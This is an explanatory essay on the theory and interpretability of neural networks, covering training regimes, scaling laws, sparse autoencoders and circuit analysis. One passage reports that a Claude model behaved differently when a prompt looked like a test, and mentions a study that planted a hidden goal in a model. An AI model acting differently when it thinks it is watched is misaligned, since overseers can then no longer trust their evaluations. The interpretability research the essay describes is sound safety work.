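A second way to simplify a network is to give it a very large number, n, of hidden units. The output is then a sum of n contributions, one from each unit. To keep the sum from growing with n, the designer multiplies it by a small factor, and the choice of factor matters a great deal.

At the start the weights are random, so the n hidden units' contributions have random signs and their sum is about √n. Multiplying the sum by 1/√n therefore keeps the output near 1. The slope for each weight also contains this factor, so in one training step with an ordinary learning rate, each weight moves by about 1/√n. That movement is multiplied by the factor again when it reaches the output, so each unit changes the output by about 1/n. All n units move in the helpful direction, so the total change is about 1. With 10,000 hidden units, the network can change its answer completely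 while a typical weight of size 1 moves by only about 0.01.

Researchers call this the lazy regime. Since the weights hardly move, the output is very nearly a straight-line function of them, and training reduces to a form of linear regression, which statisticians have understood for a long time. The whole process depends on one function, the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here ∇f(x) lists how much the output for x would change with each weight, and the dot means multiplying corresponding entries and adding the results. K(x, x′) measures how far a training step on the example x′ shifts the answer for x. Theorists can use it to calculate the expected error on new data before anyone trains the network. But the hidden units of a lazy network respond at the end of training almost exactly as they did at the start, so the network has learned no new features. The theory of lazy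 networks also tends to overestimate how many examples real networks need.

The alternative is to use a factor of 1/n. The output then starts close to zero, and each weight must move by about 1 to change the output by about 1, which requires a learning rate n times as large. In this rich regime, hidden units change what they respond to. Simon and colleagues reproduced a small experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues that shows both regimes at one width. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. With a small multiplier on the output, the 200 sets of weights grew and clustered along the three directions the smaller network used. With a multiplier 300 times larger, the weights barely moved, though the loss still fell.

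*Deep neural networks are not opaque*, a forum post that summarises a textbook by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, reports that a network must be wide but not infinitely wide to learn features. According to Simon and colleagues, theorists now widely accept that infinitely wide networks can learn features. Both statements are right, because the textbook starts from the lazy scaling, in which feature learning disappears as the width grows, and the newer results use a scaling that preserves it.

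The rich regime also has a practical use. If the right learning rate is η₀ times the width, then η₀ doesn't depend on the width, so an engineer can find it on a small network and use it on a large one. In deep networks, the right learning rate scales with a power of the width that depends on the layer and the training rule. Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out a complete set of these powers in 2021 and called it Maximal Update Parameterization, or µP. Yang and others then trained transformers of several widths on Wikipedia text. The best learning rate fell as the networks got wider under the usual settings, but stayed almost the same under µP. This saves money, because a company may be able to afford a hundred trial runs of a small model but only one of the large one.

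µP is probably the best practical advertisement for learning mechanics, but it needs two qualifications. The proofs concern infinite width, and they do not fully explain why the best learning rate settles down so quickly at the widths people actually use. And a rough count of powers of n, like the one above, already gives much of the rule. Its success therefore lends less support to the elaborate mathematics around it than one might think, although a principle that fits on half a page is also what one would hope for.

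Theorists have treated other settings similarly. Doubling both the learning rate and the number of examples in each batch, while halving the number of steps, keeps training on nearly the same path. For the adaptive training rules that most language models use, the learning rate should grow only with the square root of the batch size. Theorists are less sure how to treat depth, because it can be taken to infinity in two ways that lead to different networks, and nobody knows which is more relevant.

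All this rests on an assumption that Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. They suppose that a real network approximates an infinite one, as a weather forecaster's grid approximates a continuous atmosphere, so being finite makes the network less accurate but saves computation. Nobody has proved the hypothesis or even stated it precisely, but someone could refute it by finding a general benefit of finite size that no infinite network could have.

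### The edge of stability

A learning rate that is too large makes training overshoot. Suppose the loss is a simple bowl, L = ½ax², where x is the distance from the bottom and a is the curvature. The slope is ax, so a step of gradient descent takes x to

x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηa. The error shrinks only if this number lies between −1 and 1, which requires a to be less than 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.1, that limit is 20. At a = 18 the multiplier is −0.8, so x jumps from one side of the bowl to the other but gets closer to the bottom each time, and after ten steps the error is about a tenth of its starting size. At a = 22 the multiplier is −1.2, and after ten steps the error is about six times its starting size.

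The loss of a real network has a different curvature in each direction, and researchers call the largest curvature the sharpness. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen, later one of the fourteen, and his colleagues trained three kinds of network on a standard set of small photographs, using the whole set for each step. The sharpness rose steadily until it reached 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value. With a smaller learning rate, it rose further before it levelled off. The bowl calculation predicts that training diverges when the sharpness exceeds 2/η, but the loss kept falling over the long run.

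Training stays stable because the curvature of a real loss varies from place to place. Let z be the position in some other direction, so that the loss contains the term ½a(z)x². The slope of this term along z is ½a′(z)x², where a′(z) is the rate at which the curvature changes with z. Gradient descent therefore moves z towards lower curvature, and does so faster when the swings in x are bigger. If the sharpness climbs past 2/η, the swings grow and push the network into a flatter region. Once the sharpness drops below 2/η, the swings shrink again. Alex Damian and colleagues gave a general account of this feedback in 2022.

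Cohen and others went further in 2025 and modelled the whole path, splitting it into a smooth average path and the swings around it. The swings average to zero but their squares do not, so the average path includes an additional push towards flatter regions, with a strength that depends on the mean of x². Reynolds found a similar term when he averaged the equations of a fluid, but he had no way to calculate it. Theorists can calculate the term for training because the swings must be just large enough to hold the sharpness at 2/η. The equations for the average therefore close, which they never did for turbulence. The resulting path closely matches the training of realistic networks for several training rules.

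This is a strong result because it predicts a trajectory, not just a final number. But it applies to training that uses all the data at every step. Engineers nearly always use small batches, for which theorists have comparable results only in special cases. Nobody can yet explain quantitatively why the sharpness of realistic networks rises. It is also unclear why ending in a flatter region sometimes helps a network on new data.

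### Scaling laws

The most useful regularity in deep learning is about the test loss, which is the average error on examples that the network did not train on. Within one family of networks it follows a power law in the amount of data, and similar laws hold for the size of the network and the amount of computing:

L(P) = L∞ + A / P^α

P is the number of training examples (or words), L∞ is a floor that no amount of data can get below, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Companies use such laws to decide how large a model to train. Researchers have proposed that the exponent α reflects the number of dimensions in the data, the way networks pack many features into few units, or power laws in the tasks themselves. It may also depend on the architecture and training rule. But Simon and colleagues write that no framework can reliably predict the exponents in advance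 across realistic settings.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) have probably come closest to deriving training from a few principles, in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They consider language models with plenty of units and computing power but limited training text, and ask how much of the preceding text can help such a model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one).

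Tokens that stand n places apart in a text are correlated, and the correlation weakens with distance roughly as n^(−β). A sample of P tokens also contains chance correlations of about 1/√P. A model can learn only from correlations that stand out above this noise. Setting n^(−β) equal to 1/√P gives the longest useful distance:

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

A longer view helps because it makes the next token less uncertain. Even an ideal reader of the previous n tokens can't be sure what follows, but the uncertainty falls towards its floor roughly as n^(−γ). Put n* in place of n, and the part of the loss above the floor falls as

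P^(−γ/(2β))

β and γ are supposed to be properties of the text. Cagnetta and colleagues measured them for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last column is calculated from the exponent.

| Text | β | γ | Predicted exponent | Data needed to halve the loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 | About 42 times as much |
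| WikiText | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 | About 140 times as much |

They then trained many small transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The measured exponents matched the predictions, within the margins of error, over most of the range they checked. They also plotted how the loss falls for predictions from one previous token, from two, and so on. These curves look different, but they nearly coincided after rescaling by the powers given by β and γ, much as the curves for Guggenheim's eight fluids did.

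The work is impressive, and its formula has no adjustable constants, but the prediction relies on trained networks as well as the text. There are far too many possible contexts to count, so Cagnetta and colleagues had to estimate γ from the losses of their best-trained networks. Several other kinds of model gave consistent curves, including one that only looks up matching strings of text, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns everything within its useful distance, an assumption the researchers expect to fail for shallow networks.

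The bigger question is whether the formula holds over a wider range. In the experiments, the useful distance was a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and process over a hundred thousand at a time, and nobody has tested the formula at that scale. The correlations in WikiText do not follow a single power law, and the table's value of β applies only to distances up to about 32 tokens.

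### Do different networks learn the same thing?

Wilson's theory of critical points was possible because different materials behave in the same way near their critical points. Simon and colleagues see hints of the same thing in networks. Image generators turn random noise into a picture, and generators of different designs produce nearly identical pictures from the same noise. In networks that sort images into classes, the last hidden layer's representations of each class cluster together, and the clusters are equally far apart, so three classes form an equilateral triangle. Behaviour shared by many systems should depend only on what they have in common, so its explanation should be simpler than a description of any one of them.

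The boldest claim of this kind is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in which Minyoung Huh and colleagues suggested in 2024 that networks are converging on a shared model of reality. They gave pictures to image networks and the pictures' captions to language models, then compared the networks' representations. A network's representation of an input is the list of activations that the input produces in one of the network's layers. The better the language model, the more similar its representations appeared to be to those of the image networks.

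Similarity is hard to measure, however. One common method, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two networks by building a table for each of how similarly it represents every pair of inputs, then scoring how well the tables agree. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that large networks get high scores partly by chance. When a layer has many units compared with the number of inputs in the test, even unrelated representations score well above zero. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by luck.

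Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer go with the pictures, then compute the best match again. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. They do this many times, take the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed as the new zero, and rescale the scores above it. Across 204 pairs of image and language models, this correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45.

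For each of 1,024 inputs, a more modest measure takes the ten others that one network represents most similarly and counts how many are also in the other network's top ten. Chance agreement is only about 1%, however wide the networks are, and the correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after correction. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or on the overall shape of the representation.

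*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conclusion mixes up two differences between the measures. The count of shared neighbours is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The researchers therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. If the inputs are towns, all connected by the shortest possible total length of road, the measure is the share of roads that two networks have in common. After correction, this share also rose with the models' ability. The trend weakened when the researchers also required the lengths of the shared roads to agree, and under strict requirements it flattened out for both neighbours and roads.

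The distinction between relations and distances looks sound, but the global measure may be less global than it seems, because it partly repeats the local one. The shortest road network always connects each town to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of its roads. For now, we can most safely say that capable networks increasingly agree on which things are similar, but much less on how similar they are. A theorist can hope to explain that agreement, but it is far weaker than the agreement between water and iron, which have the same critical exponent.

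### What the theory leaves out

Besides the objections about data and about AI systems doing the work first, Simon and colleagues answer several others, including that capable people have already looked for a theory for decades. They reply that other sciences also developed slowly, that many of the effects a theory must explain appeared only when networks became large, and that physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists have since joined the search. But more people and better experiments make a discovery more likely only if there is something to discover, so the argument has to rest on the results themselves.

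Another objection is that the networks theorists can solve are very primitive compared with a language model. The fourteen concede most of this. They expect a theory that builds all the way up to language models to take a long time, and until then they hope for "local theories" of particular pieces. µP is a good example, since it works on large transformers that nobody can otherwise explain. Scaling laws, which they also cite, are a weaker example, because experimenters found them and engineers would use them even if no theorist had studied them.

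*Quick paper review*, a critical post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, disagrees with the paper about how useful the theory already is. Even *Learning mechanics*, an announcement of the paper by Imbue, the company where Simon works, describes a field that trains its networks largely by intuition, folklore and trial and error. Much of the theory explains effects that experimenters had already reported, such as the edge of stability. The exponents from Cagnetta and colleagues are more persuasive because they came from a formula that the training curves could have contradicted.

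The most important objection for opacity is that a theory of weights and gradients is too fine-grained to show what a model does, which is what people care about. Simon and colleagues answer that scientists can study networks at several levels, as they do living things. Learning mechanics would be the physics, mechanistic interpretability the biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals the psychology. They expect every level to be necessary and accept that learning mechanics is the farthest from behaviour.

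Even a complete learning mechanics would describe aggregate quantities of training, not what a given model will output. A scaling law predicts the same loss for two models of the same size trained on the same amount of similar text, even if only one of them outputs the right capital for Switzerland. There are partial exceptions, such as Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli's 2025 finding that they could calculate the individual pictures some small image generators produce fairly accurately from the training images and a few assumptions about the architecture, but nobody has done anything similar for a language model.

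The post *Deep neural networks are not opaque* compares the quantities in the textbook by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin to the temperature and pressure of a gas, and concludes from them that networks aren't opaque. One reader responded with the example of GPT-3 stating that Geneva is the capital of Switzerland. The theory in the book did not seem to help anyone tell from the model's weights whether it had the fact wrong or was deliberately giving a wrong answer. The post's author conceded that the reader might be right. To answer the question, someone would have to find where that particular network stores what it has learned about Switzerland, and how it uses it.

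## Can the workings of a trained network be read off and explained?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find where a network stores what it has learned about Switzerland, for example, and how it uses that knowledge. They have explained a few small networks completely. In large language models they have found many meaningful parts and some partial mechanisms, but the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that even a well-tested explanation often leaves out some of what produces the behaviour.

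### Why single units are hard to read

The simplest approach is to look at the inputs that make a single unit most active. This sometimes works. In image networks, researchers found early layers that respond to edges and later ones that respond to more complex patterns. In text networks, they found single units that track quotation marks or the length of a line. But many units respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things, so no short label fits them.

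The leading explanation is superposition. It holds that a network stores more features than it has units, by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations instead of a unit of its own. Three features can share two units if their directions are spread evenly around a circle:

feature 1 = (1, 0), feature 2 = (−0.5, 0.87), feature 3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

To measure how strongly a feature is present, a later layer can multiply the two activations by the feature's two numbers and add the results. If only feature 1 is present, the measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Applying max(0, z) turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the layer still finds the right features but at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel out and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works only when few features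 are present at once. The first unit, examined on its own, reacts to all three features.

A larger network with 1,000 units could represent far more than 1,000 features with little interference, because two random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space typically overlap by only about 1/√1000, or 0.03.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. It predicts units that respond to several things, but such units can also arise in networks that have enough units for every feature. Also, not every feature is a single direction. Networks seem to represent some concepts as curves or other shapes, and a method that looks only for single directions may break these into pieces.

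### Separating the features

If superposition is right, researchers have to recover the directions without knowing in advance what they stand for. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It converts a list of activations, h, into a longer list of feature strengths, z, and then rebuilds the activations from those strengths. Training minimises

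‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

where ĥ is the rebuilt list. The first term measures the error, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers then look at the passages that activate each feature most and give it a label. They have extracted millions of features from language models in this way. Many of these are easier to label than single units, and turning some of them up or down changes what the model writes.

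The penalty makes the autoencoder understate the features it finds. If one feature accounts for an activation of size 1 and λ is 0.2, the autoencoder minimises (1 − z)² + 0.2z, which is smallest at z = 0.9 rather than 1. Newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features, but other problems remain. Barez and colleagues report that in a poorly tuned autoencoder, between a tenth and a half of the features almost never activate. Other features fail to activate on some inputs they appear to cover. For example, a feature for words that begin with S may not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word has absorbed part of the S feature's direction.

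The most worrying result is that the features depend on chance. When researchers train the same autoencoder on the same data from different random starting weights, often fewer than half of the features recur. If the features were the network's working parts, one would expect the same ones each time. Common and clearly defined features do tend to recur, so the method probably finds something real, but a rare feature from a single autoencoder is weak evidence of how the network works.

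Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that using a sparse autoencoder means assuming a theory in which features are linear directions and only a few are active at a time. They argue that every method needs assumptions of this kind, so researchers cannot rely on the data alone.

### Tracing a circuit and testing it

To explain a behaviour, researchers need to identify both the features involved and the circuit that connects them. A transformer's two main kinds of component are attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and blocks of hidden units, which transform the information at each position. Every component adds its output to a running total, which later components take as their input. Because the total is a sum, researchers can separate the contributions.

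The best-known circuit continues repeated sequences. Given the text A B C A B, the model should predict C. In a small two-layer transformer, an attention head in the first layer adds to each position some information about the token before it, so the position of C includes the information that B came before it. At the second B, a head in the second layer finds that position and copies the C. This circuit works for any tokens, including combinations that did not appear in the model's training data.

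Researchers test such an account by interfering with the model, for example through activation patching. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Switzerland is" with "Bern", which it scores 4 points higher than "Paris". A researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is", records one component's activations, and inserts them into the same component in the Swiss run. If Bern's lead falls from 4 points to 1, the component matters a great deal to this answer. If nothing changes, it probably doesn't, though another component may have compensated.

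Removing a good circuit should damage the behaviour it is meant to explain, and keeping it while disrupting the rest of the network should preserve that behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits rarely pass both tests while remaining small, and they typically account for 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

### One network explained from end to end

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues explained a small network much more completely. They had trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and taking the remainder after dividing by 113. Training covered only some of the possible sums, but the network got the others right too, so it must have learned a method.

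Its method turns addition into rotation. For a modulus p and a whole number k, it represents the number a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/p, which is a point on a circle, and does the same for b. It then adds the two angles by multiplying the cosines and sines together, using an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

A matching identity gives the sine. Finally the network gives each possible answer c the score

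cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. Since p is prime and k is smaller than p, this happens only when a + b − c is a multiple of p, which makes c the right answer.

If p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the sum is 9 and the remainder is 2. With k = 1, the score for c = 2 is cos(2π), or 1.

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
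| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Total for k = 1, 2 and 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The bottom row shows why several values of k help. With only one, the neighbours of the right answer also get fairly high scores. For p = 113 they would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. Different values of k give high scores to different wrong answers, so these tend to cancel when the network adds the scores, while the right answer gets 1 every time. The trained network used only a handful of values. When Nanda and colleagues removed one of them, the network's answers got much worse, but removing the unused values did no harm.

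Nobody programmed this method into the network, and a person can follow every step by hand to work out any sum. So training can produce a network that looks opaque but has a short, complete explanation. This was a favourable case, however, because the researchers chose a task with a compact mathematical solution and already knew the mathematics that describes it.

The right answers alone would not have revealed the method, because a network could get every sum right in another way. It could take the midpoint between the two points on the circle. The line from the centre through this midpoint lies halfway between the two angles, and doubling the halfway angle gives their sum. In the example, the angles are about 257° and 206°, the halfway angle is 231.4°, and twice that is 462.9°, or one full turn plus 102.9°, the angle for 2. To tell the two methods apart, a researcher would have to look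 inside the network or notice that the second method gives weaker scores when the two points lie far apart, because their midpoint is then close to the centre.

### What happens in language models

In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used features to trace circuits in language models. They first trained a replacement for the model's blocks of hidden units that uses sparse features to produce nearly the same outputs. For a given prompt, they could then calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one and draw a graph from the prompt's words to the model's output. They removed weak links, grouped and labelled the features, and tested parts of the graph by changing features in the original model.

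The graph explains the original model only to the extent that the replacement works like the original. When Ameisen and colleagues ran a replacement for an 18-layer model by itself, its most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. They can make the two agree exactly on any one prompt by adding corrections for whatever the features missed, but this agreement is no evidence for the explanation, because the corrections would produce it even if the replacement were bad.

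The replacements also copy the attention patterns from the original run. The graph can therefore show how the model uses the information its attention heads gather, but not why the heads attended to particular tokens. Barez and colleagues report that the replacements are more accurate on recalled facts and grammar than on arithmetic and complex reasoning. Most methods also explain the choice of a single token, while many behaviours people care about, such as carrying out a plan, take hundreds of tokens.

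The replacement is also bigger than what it replaces, because each feature needs separate weights for every later layer it affects. By Barez and colleagues' formula, an 18-layer model with 32 features per layer for each number in the running total has about 28 times as many weights as an ordinary transformer of the same shape. Only a small share of the features is active on any prompt, so an explanation of one output can still be fairly short, but an explanation of the whole model in these terms would be longer than the model.

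Barez and colleagues note that autoencoders with more accurate reconstructions often do no better on practical tasks. Researchers who already know which concept they are looking for may do better to train a simple detector for it on labelled examples.

### Ambitious and pragmatic researchers

Results like these have helped split the field. Some researchers, such as Leo Gao, still aim to reverse-engineer whole models, because a partial explanation could miss the mechanism that makes a model dangerous. They propose to test explanations loosely at first and more strictly as methods improve. Gao accepts that current tools fall far short of the goal.

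Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, is now one of the pragmatic researchers. These researchers choose tasks that resemble future safety problems and use whatever method works, even one that ignores the model's internals. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when a prompt looked like a test. Researchers found a direction in its activations that they could suppress to make it behave less as if it was being tested. This gave them a better idea of how it would normally act, though they hadn't explained how it recognises a test. In another project, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it using different methods.

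The pragmatic turn is weak evidence about whether opacity is permanent. People may give up on a complete explanation because it is impossible, because it would take too long, or because they don't need one. Barez and colleagues name incomplete explanations, poor scaling and unreliable control as the main limitations, and call these "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". They point to active research on each problem, which gives some reason to expect progress but doesn't establish that no fundamental barrier exists. They offer no argument in the survey for that stronger claim.

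### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the belief behind this confidence the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It holds that people can understand the algorithms that allow networks to generalise, or do well on inputs that were not in their training data. In the strong form of the principle, people can understand everything important to such a system's behaviour, and in the weak form, they can understand most of it.

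The principle would fail if networks relied on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which matter to a network's behaviour but which nobody could come to understand, even with plenty of time, good explanations and tools to extend their memory. A network may also use many concepts that people lack today, but this difficulty is temporary if people could learn them, as students learn what a derivative is. If networks contain many alien concepts, their opacity is a limit of principle.

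Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer the principle as a conjecture and give no arguments for it. They compare it to the result that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and hope for a similar result about minds and explanations. But the principle as they state it applies only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which nobody has defined yet. Until someone does, the strong form is hard to refute, because its defenders could always say that an incomprehensible network falls outside the class.

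Modular addition supports the principle a little, because the network's method was surprising but used only familiar trigonometry. But people picked that task for its simplicity, so one success on it is weak evidence about a model that has learned from a large part of the internet. The principle also covers less than it seems to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on loose collections of faulty rules of thumb. Some facts, such as Bern being the capital of Switzerland, also don't follow from any algorithm.

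### Too many explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that each network has a single explanation, and that a good account must match the network at every step, not just in its outputs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's usual criteria can single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit in it. They considered only explanations made of logic gates, such as AND, which outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and OR, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1.

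They first looked for circuits and found 85 different ones that each gave the right answers with the rest of the network deleted. Then they tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, by choosing a cutoff and treating activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0.

A unit that counts the ones in the input can be read as either of two logic gates. Its activation is 0, 1 or 2, so it acts as an OR gate if the cutoff is between 0 and 1, and as an AND gate if the cutoff is between 1 and 2. Méloux and colleagues kept an interpretation only if its gates fitted together in the same way as the units. In the network with two hidden units that counts and cancels, this requirement rules out the AND reading of the counting unit. Under that reading, both hidden units would give 0 for no ones and for a single one, but the correct outputs for those inputs differ. In the larger network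 many more combinations survived, an average of 536 for each circuit and 45,543 in all.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for a place in the network where it might run. The same function can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". To test whether certain units hold the value of "A or B", a researcher copies their activations from one run into another and checks whether the output changes as it should if the network runs the algorithm. The team tried only two algorithms but found 159 ways of placing them in the network that passed every such test, including at least one for each algorithm.

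Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation by the first approach, and fewer than 2% did by the second. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, a search of the last few layers alone found 3,209 valid circuits.

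These numbers probably overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units. But a network with spare capacity may contain several copies of a mechanism and use them together, in which case each explanation is partly right. Logic gates may also be the wrong vocabulary, since saying that a unit counts is simpler than arguing about whether it is an OR or an AND. The number of explanations also fell when the researchers trained one network on up to four functions at once, which suggests that networks with less spare capacity allow fewer competing explanations. Large language models have far more to learn, but nobody has shown that the problem disappears in them.

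Méloux and colleagues consider whether a unique explanation is needed. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that start from different quantities and make the same predictions, and nobody thinks this makes mechanics opaque. But physicists can translate one formulation into the other. Two accounts that assign different gates to the same unit may have no such translation, and they could lead to different expectations about what would happen if someone modified the network.

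People can understand thousands of explanations here but cannot tell which to believe, and this is a different problem from having no explanation. Stricter criteria might help. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out.

### When two explanations are the same

Counting rival explanations requires a way to tell when two of them differ. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. They can test this without knowing what either explanation is. They make variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour, then compare the networks' internal activations. If one network's activations are as similar to the other network's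 as to those of its own variants, the two probably work in the same way. They score this from 0, for networks that are always distinguishable, to 1.

Sun and Toneva first tried the score on networks whose algorithms they had chosen. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs that used different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs that mixed sorting with counting averaged 0.01. So the score seems to reflect how much two algorithms differ, as well as whether they differ.

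Sun and Toneva then compared two families of language model, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that the GPT-2 models they studied share one circuit for this task and the Pythia models share another. The scores agreed with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If a small model works in the same way as a large one, researchers could study the small one instead. But a few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, for unknown reasons. Sun and Toneva also used the known circuits to decide which parts they could safely alter, so any mistakes in those circuits carry over into their test.

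Some of the multiplicity of circuits comes from the way researchers search for them. They usually define a behaviour by a set of examples. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) note in *Certified Circuits* that replacing a few examples with equivalent ones can change the circuit a great deal. In an image network, the circuit for African crocodiles included a unit that responds to birds. They instead run the search many times, each time on a random selection of the examples, and keep only the parts found in nearly every run.

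They can prove that such parts are stable. Suppose each run omits each example with 90% probability, and someone then changes five examples. About 59% of runs (0.9⁵) omit all five, so the change can affect at most about 41% of runs. A part that turned up in more than 95% of runs before the change will still turn up in more than half.

The circuits that remained were smaller. For language tasks, they had up to 80% fewer connections and were at least as accurate. For images unlike those used in the search, accuracy rose by up to 56%. The crocodile circuit no longer included the bird unit. This suggests that some rival explanations are accidents of a small sample and that researchers can remove them. But the proof covers only changes to the examples, not changes to the search method, so a different method could still find a different circuit that is just as stable.

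## Is what a network has learned too much for a short explanation?

Even if researchers found a stable and correct circuit for every behaviour of a large language model, the full account might be too long for anyone to read, because the model has stored so many separate facts. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, use balloons as an example. Adults know that balloons are rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. None of this follows from anything more general, and people know similar things about thousands of other objects. A network that matches this human knowledge has to get it from the world and store it.

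The argument works only if an explanation has to be short. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) reports that more and more computer scientists believe "to understand is to compress". Lillicrap and Kording claim, more cautiously, that people have so far needed a compact description to understand anything meaningfully.

### The shortest description

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For a string of bits x,

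K(x) = length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops

A million zeros have low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. So do the first million digits of π, although they look patternless. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list of results. The choice of programming language hardly matters for long strings, because a program of fixed length can translate from one language to another.

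Most long strings are like the coin tosses, and a count proves it. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. A program is also a string of bits, and only 2^(n−c) − 1 programs are shorter than n − c bits. Each prints at most one string, so

share of strings with K(x) < n − c is less than 2^(−c)

Fewer than one in 1,024 strings of any given length can be produced by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string, and fewer than one in a million by a program more than 20 bits shorter.

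But this count applies to strings picked at random, and nobody picks weights that way. The weights of the network that adds modulo 113 looked patternless too, until Nanda and colleagues found the circles in them. Calculating K can't settle the matter either, because no program can calculate it for every string. Finding a short program for x proves that K(x) is small, but failing to find one doesn't prove that K(x) is large. Aaronson still values the definition (*In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity*) because it turns vague intuitions about patterns into statements that people can prove.

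*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) applies the definition to AI systems. It treats an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the model, and proves that any explanation much simpler than the model must differ from it on some input. The proof is that if a shorter program matched the model on every input, it would itself be a program for the model, so the model would be less complex than we supposed.

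This limit is weaker than it sounds. The input on which the explanation and the network differ may be gibberish that nobody will ever type, and Rao shows that an explanation for a limited range of inputs can be much simpler than one for all of them. His definition also counts only imitations as explanations, but Carnot explained why steam engines waste heat without producing anything that imitates an engine.

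### How many books a model can hold

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a network can store by training small language models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. Encoding a string with a model that has learned nothing takes all 704 bits. It takes fewer if the model has memorised part of the string, because the model predicts that part with confidence. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so any saving must come from memorisation.

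The total saving rose as the researchers added strings, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights can hold

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

A book of plain text takes up about 600 kilobytes, so this is roughly 6,000 books. Reading one a week would take 115 years.

The estimate is rough because the models in this test had at most about 20 million weights, so applying it to 8 billion is an extrapolation by a factor of 400. Training does not always find the best way to store the strings, so the true capacity may be higher. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar test on another family of small transformers, which stored only about 0.78 bits per weight. That would reduce the library to 1,300 books, which is still far too much for a short explanation.

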